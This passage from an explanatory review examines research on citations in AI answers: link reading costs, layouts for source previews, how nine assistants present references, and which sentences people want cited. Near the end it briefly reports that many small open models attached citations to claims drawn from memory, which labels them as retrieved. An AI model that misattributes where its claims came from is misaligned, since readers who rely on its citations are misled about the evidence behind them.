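It is much less clear whether links also harm understanding. Participants answered 62% of the comprehension questions correctly when they could click, against 89% on the static pages, but Fitzsimmons and colleagues warn against reading this gap as a serious loss of understanding. On the static pages, people answered four questions after every page and knew what to expect. With working links, they got one question on fewer than half of the pages and may have treated it as an interruption. They could also leave a page before finishing it.

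Madrid and colleagues tested the number of links more directly. They split a 4,440-word text on neuropsychology into 21 pages, each with either three or eight links, and analysed the results of 42 students who knew little about the subject. The number of links did not affect how much the students learned. They learned more when the program pointed out the links most closely related to the page they had just read, which fits the idea that the harm comes from jumping between unrelated texts.

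The links were in a menu that stayed hidden until the students finished each page. The experiment therefore gives evidence about how people choose and follow links, but can't show how links inside a sentence affect reading. With about ten people in each of four groups, it could also have missed a fairly large effect.

### From web pages to AI answers

A blue link on a web page is usually a word that the reader would have read anyway, so the eye-tracking results are a good guide to named links, such as "According to Cool Cosmos" with the site's name as the link. Fitzsimmons and colleagues didn't test bracketed numbers, which add characters to the line, or author–year references, which add many more. The length of author–year references may be one reason the researchers voting in SciArena preferred answers with fewer citations.

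AI answers are also less crowded with markers than some of the sentences in these experiments. In *Seeing to Think?* (He and Liu, 2026), 372 Americans discussed a policy question with an AI model that searched the web, and each saw about 26 citations over the whole conversation, or roughly one for every 300 characters (50 words). Three coloured words in a one-line sentence barely slowed readers, so merely seeing links at this density is unlikely to slow anyone noticeably.

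None of this applies to someone listening to an answer. A reader can skip a small numbered marker, but a spoken answer has to either include it or omit it.

Ding and colleagues varied the number of citations in AI answers, giving people none, one or five. They measured trust and hovering, so their experiment can't show whether five citations made an answer harder to read.

*Not All Transparency Is Equal* (He and Liu, 2025) is the best comparison of AI conversations with and without visible sources. Its 394 participants questioned an AI model about universal health care, the regulation of social media or gene editing in humans, and then wrote a short essay. One group saw no sources. The others saw numbered citations, with the source details in a collapsible list, a card that appeared on hovering, a section below the answer or a sidebar. Average writing time was 326 seconds in the group without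 sources and 311 to 340 seconds in the groups with them, and the differences could easily be chance. Essay length didn't reliably differ either.

Visible sources might still have affected what people learned. He and Liu asked participants about their knowledge before and after the conversation. For the sidebar, compared with no sources, the estimated effect on knowledge gain was

effect = −1.93 + 0.08 × (number of citations)

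in the units of their statistical model. They read this as a sign that visible sources reduce learning when there are few of them and increase it when there are many.

But the −1.93 is the effect of a sidebar with no citations in it, which presumably nobody saw. The effect reaches zero at about 24 citations for the sidebar and about 26 for sources below the answer. The average in the 2026 study, which used the same AI model and the same three topics, was 26. So in a typical conversation, visible sources probably made little difference to how much people thought they had learned.

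Interest in the topic is a possible exception. At 26 citations, the estimated effect on interest is still negative in three of the four designs, though the published figures aren't enough to calculate a margin of error at that point. If the effect is real, it may be because citations make reading an answer feel more like required work.

The researchers also didn't control how many citations people saw. People who asked more questions, or asked about better-documented topics, got more citations and might have learned more anyway. The researchers adjusted for the number and length of questions, but they couldn't adjust for everything that made some conversations richer than others. A proper test would give people the same answer with two, ten or twenty markers, then measure reading time and understanding.

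### Numbers in the line, previews and side panels

Nearly all commercial assistants display references in more than one way. In *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, Ouyang and Narechania (2026) put 30 questions to nine assistants in July 2025, including ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek. All nine placed references in the text. Six also used a sidebar, five a list below the answer and two a list above it, and seven reacted when the user hovered over a reference. The number of references varied widely. Claude gave exactly 10 every time, while ChatGPT averaged 9.5 and DeepSeek 2.1.

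Twelve undergraduates then used all nine systems and judged whether the answers were accurate. ChatGPT had the highest rates of hovering and clicking, at about 22% and 12%, and hovering was more common than clicking for every system. Satisfaction was mostly above 4 out of 5, even for systems with less accurate references.

Twelve students are too few to rank nine products. The paper's main text also doesn't specify whether the rates refer to answers or to individual references. If people hovered over 22% of ChatGPT's references, they checked about two per answer, which is a fair amount. If they hovered over a reference in 22% of answers, they ignored the sources most of the time, even though their task was to judge accuracy.

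In their 2026 study, He and Liu compared the placements more carefully by giving each participant only one of the four designs. Every design had numbers in the text and showed a title, site name and short extract for each source.

| Where the details appeared | Times people hovered over source details | Times people opened a source | Total time reading opened sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| In a collapsible list above the answer | 5.5 | 4.5 | 69 seconds |
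| In a card, on hovering over the number | 6.2 | 1.2 | 23 seconds |
| In a list below the answer | 26.0 | 2.2 | 41 seconds |
| In a sidebar, level with the number | 33.1 | 2.6 | 52 seconds |

The hover counts for the sidebar and the list below the answer are probably inflated, because both designs kept the source details on screen, where a cursor could cross them on its way to something else. The number of sources people opened is a better measure of interest, and by that measure the collapsible list, which hid the details, did best. People who could see a preview may not have needed to open the page. Those with the collapsible list often clicked the citation number, which took them straight to the source.

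A preview can therefore speed up a proper check or replace it. If the extract contains the sentence that supports the claim, the reader doesn't need to open the page. If it contains only the first lines of an article on the right subject, the reader may be satisfied without having seen any evidence. The choice of extract therefore matters more than whether it appears in a card or a sidebar.

Participants in the 2026 study had to cite at least four sources in their essays, unlike those in the 2025 study. The 2026 participants opened sources four to five times as often with the two designs that the 2025 study reports in detail. They opened them 4.5 times versus 0.85 with the collapsible list, and 1.2 times versus 0.32 with the hover card. The two studies had different participants, but the gap suggests that having a use for a source affects how often people check it at least as much as the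 layout does.

People also worked differently with each layout. After writing, people with the sidebar turned to the sources 52% of the time, compared with 39% with the hover card and 32% with the collapsible list. After inserting a citation, people with the hover card often went straight back to writing. He and Liu describe this as a trade-off between an uninterrupted workflow and verification. However, typing time and essay length didn't reliably differ between the four groups, so the sidebar's interruptions don't seem to have hindered writing much.

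He and Liu's main argument for the sidebar is that it helped people cope with many sources. A language model scored the essays for critical thinking, and the sidebar group's scores rose with the number of citations while the other groups' scores stayed flat or fell. They estimate that the sidebar group's scores overtook the collapsible list group's at about 18 citations per conversation. That may be a real advantage for research tasks, though again the number of citations depended on the conversation.

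They also report that the hover card became more tiring as citations increased. This evidence is weaker because it is one of only three statistically significant results among 42 estimates of how people rated the designs, and about two would be expected by chance.

For most answers, a small number that shows a preview when the reader hovers over it seems the best compromise, because readers who don't want the source can ignore it and others can see the evidence without leaving the sentence. A sidebar makes more sense for somebody comparing a dozen studies, but the space it takes up would make it a poor fit for a phone.

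### Which sentences people want cited

A system could also reduce clutter by marking fewer statements. An older experiment by Lorch, Lorch and Klusewitz, which Fitzsimmons and colleagues describe, suggests that this could make the remaining markers more useful. People read a four-page text and remembered the tested sentences better when those were underlined, but the benefit disappeared when half of the other sentences were underlined too. The experiment tested memory rather than checking, but a reader with time to open only two sources has a similar problem when an answer cites twenty.

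Ando and Harada (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Model Behavior with Human Citation Preferences*, asked which sentences people would choose. They took 6,000 sentences that Wikipedia editors had flagged for some problem and sorted them into eight categories. Each of 402 participants saw pairs of sentences from different categories and picked the one that needed a citation more. After removing pairs with broken sentences, the researchers had 2,596 judgments. Averaging the published results for each category gives this ranking:

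| Category | What the editors had flagged | How often people chose it |
|---|---|---|
| Medical | An unsourced health claim | 63% |
| Unclear | Text that is hard to understand | 52% |
| Jargon | Overly technical wording or unexplained abbreviations | 51% |
| Point of view | Possible bias | 49% |
| Doubt | A doubtful or disputed claim | 49% |
| Sic | An error copied exactly from the source | 47% |
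| Missing information | No clear person, time or place | 47% |
| Vague | Imprecise or evasive wording | 44% |

Each average is based on about 650 judgments, so its margin of error is roughly four percentage points. People clearly favoured medical sentences and chose vague ones less often than chance. The other six categories are too close to 50% to tell apart. Individual comparisons have only about 90 judgments each and a margin of about ten points. Ando and Harada interpret some of these comparisons, but the preference they report for citing unclear sentences over those with missing information (58% to 42%) could be due to chance.

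The medical result may partly reflect how editors selected the sentences, rather than their subject. Editors had flagged the medical sentences specifically for needing a medical citation, but had flagged most of the others for bad writing. The preference is still sensible, since a mistake about health can do more damage than a mistake about a film.

### Where models differ from people

Eleven models chose between the same pairs. The table shows how often people and five of the models picked a sentence with a given feature when one appeared in a pair.

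| | Marked "citation needed" by editors | Contains a number | Contains a personal name |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 58.7% | 61.9% | 51.7% |
| GPT-5 | 68.6% | 61.6% | 48.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 70.1% | 61.0% | 51.2% |
| DeepSeek | 73.5% | 57.3% | 42.9% |
| Llama 70B | 74.8% | 57.7% | 41.3% |
| Mistral Small | 64.5% | 48.0% | 43.9% |

Ando and Harada attribute the high figures in the "citation needed" column to a bias that models pick up from Wikipedia in their training data. That explanation is plausible, but the tendency isn't obviously a fault. Experienced editors had decided that these sentences needed a source, and the models agreed with them more than the paid participants did.

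The case for citing numbers is stronger. People chose sentences with numbers almost as often as medical ones, and a number is easy to get wrong and easy to look up. GPT-5 and Claude chose these sentences at nearly the same rate as people, while Mistral Small chose them slightly less often than chance. People showed hardly any preference for sentences with names, choosing them only 51.7% of the time, although the paper says people typically demand citations for names.

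Overall, the models made the same choice as people in 50% to 62.7% of pairs, where guessing would give 50%. Ando and Harada call this insufficient, but it might be close to the best possible score, because only one person judged each pair and nobody knows how often two people would have agreed. Suppose 65% of people would choose the same sentence in every pair. A model that always picked the more popular sentence would match a random person's choice 65% of the time, and two random people would agree in 0.65² + 0.35² ≈ 55% of pairs.

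The researchers then trained five models on about half of the judgments with direct preference optimization, a method that makes a model more likely to give the answers people preferred. The published gains are relative to each model's starting score. Converted to approximate rates of agreement, they are:

| Model | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B | 50% | 56% |
| Llama 3B | 56% | 61% |
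| Llama 70B | 62% | 61% |
| Mistral Small | 57% | 57% |
| Mistral Large | 60% | 65% |

After training, three models improved by five or six points and two didn't change meaningfully, so training can teach some models which of two sentences people would rather see cited. Ando and Harada also conclude that training weakened the influence of Wikipedia. But their results after training cover only agreement within the eight categories, so they don't show whether the models still over-selected "citation needed" sentences or started to pay more attention to numbers.

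The models also only chose between sentences written by people. Ando and Harada note that in many AI services the model places the citations, so the obvious next step is to test whether a trained model cites its own answers differently. A forced choice also can't show how many citations an answer should have, because participants couldn't say that both sentences needed one or that neither did.

Readers may prefer citations even where they don't need them. A marker is most useful when a statement is likely to be wrong, an error would do harm, and a reader could detect the error by looking at the source. The possible harm matters so much because markers take up a lot of reading time for each error caught, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose each marker delays every reader by the full 0.24 seconds from the link experiment, 11% of claims lack support, 1% of readers open the source, and half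 of those notice a problem. Each marker then leads to 0.11 × 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.00055 detected errors per reader, so people spend about seven minutes on markers for each error they catch, plus the time for the checks themselves. That is little time to spend catching a wrong drug dose, but a lot for a mistake in a film's running time.

### Statements without a source

Selective citing leaves many well-supported sentences unmarked, so a missing marker is no longer a useful warning that a statement lacks support. A system that cites selectively therefore needs another way to handle statements for which it has no source, such as labeling them or leaving them out.

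The most ambitious labels would show whether the system retrieved a claim, recalled it from training or inferred it. Models can't yet do this reliably. Most of the small open models that Abbas and colleagues tested added citations even to claims they had drawn from memory, which in effect labelled them as retrieved.

Separate detection software doesn't solve the problem. The best method in the comparison scored 0.79, where 0.5 is chance. Suppose 100 of 1,000 claims came from memory. If the detector's scores follow bell curves, a setting that catches 68 of those claims would also flag about 225 of the other 900, so more than three quarters of the "recalled" labels would be wrong. Larger models may be better at identifying where their answers came from, but testing that would require changing the retrieved passages, as Abbas's team did, because asking the model only produces another unverified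 statement.

Many sentences are also hard to describe with a single label. In the condensed answer about the two film directors, the nationalities came from the sources, but the statement that the directors came from different countries was an inference. Labeling the answer "retrieved" would hide that inference, but labeling it "inferred" would suggest that the nationalities were guesses. Showing the working behind an inference, such as the two dates used to calculate George Harrison's age, is more helpful because the reader can check each step.

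A label such as "no source found" is more modest and easier to get right, because it describes the result of a search. A program can compare the sentence with the retrieved passages without working out what happened inside the model. The program will make mistakes, as the automatic checkers in the 2026 audits did, but a reader or an auditor can repeat the comparison. The label also does not suggest that a recalled statement is false.

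Leaving out every unsourced statement would be safer, but more questions would go unanswered, as happened with the source-first systems that Worledge and colleagues tested. That may be right for a drug dose, where a chatbot should say it couldn't find the figure. For the question about Jack's mother in *30 Rock*, the model could have named Elaine Stritch with a "no source found" label, and anyone who cared could have checked the name in a few seconds.
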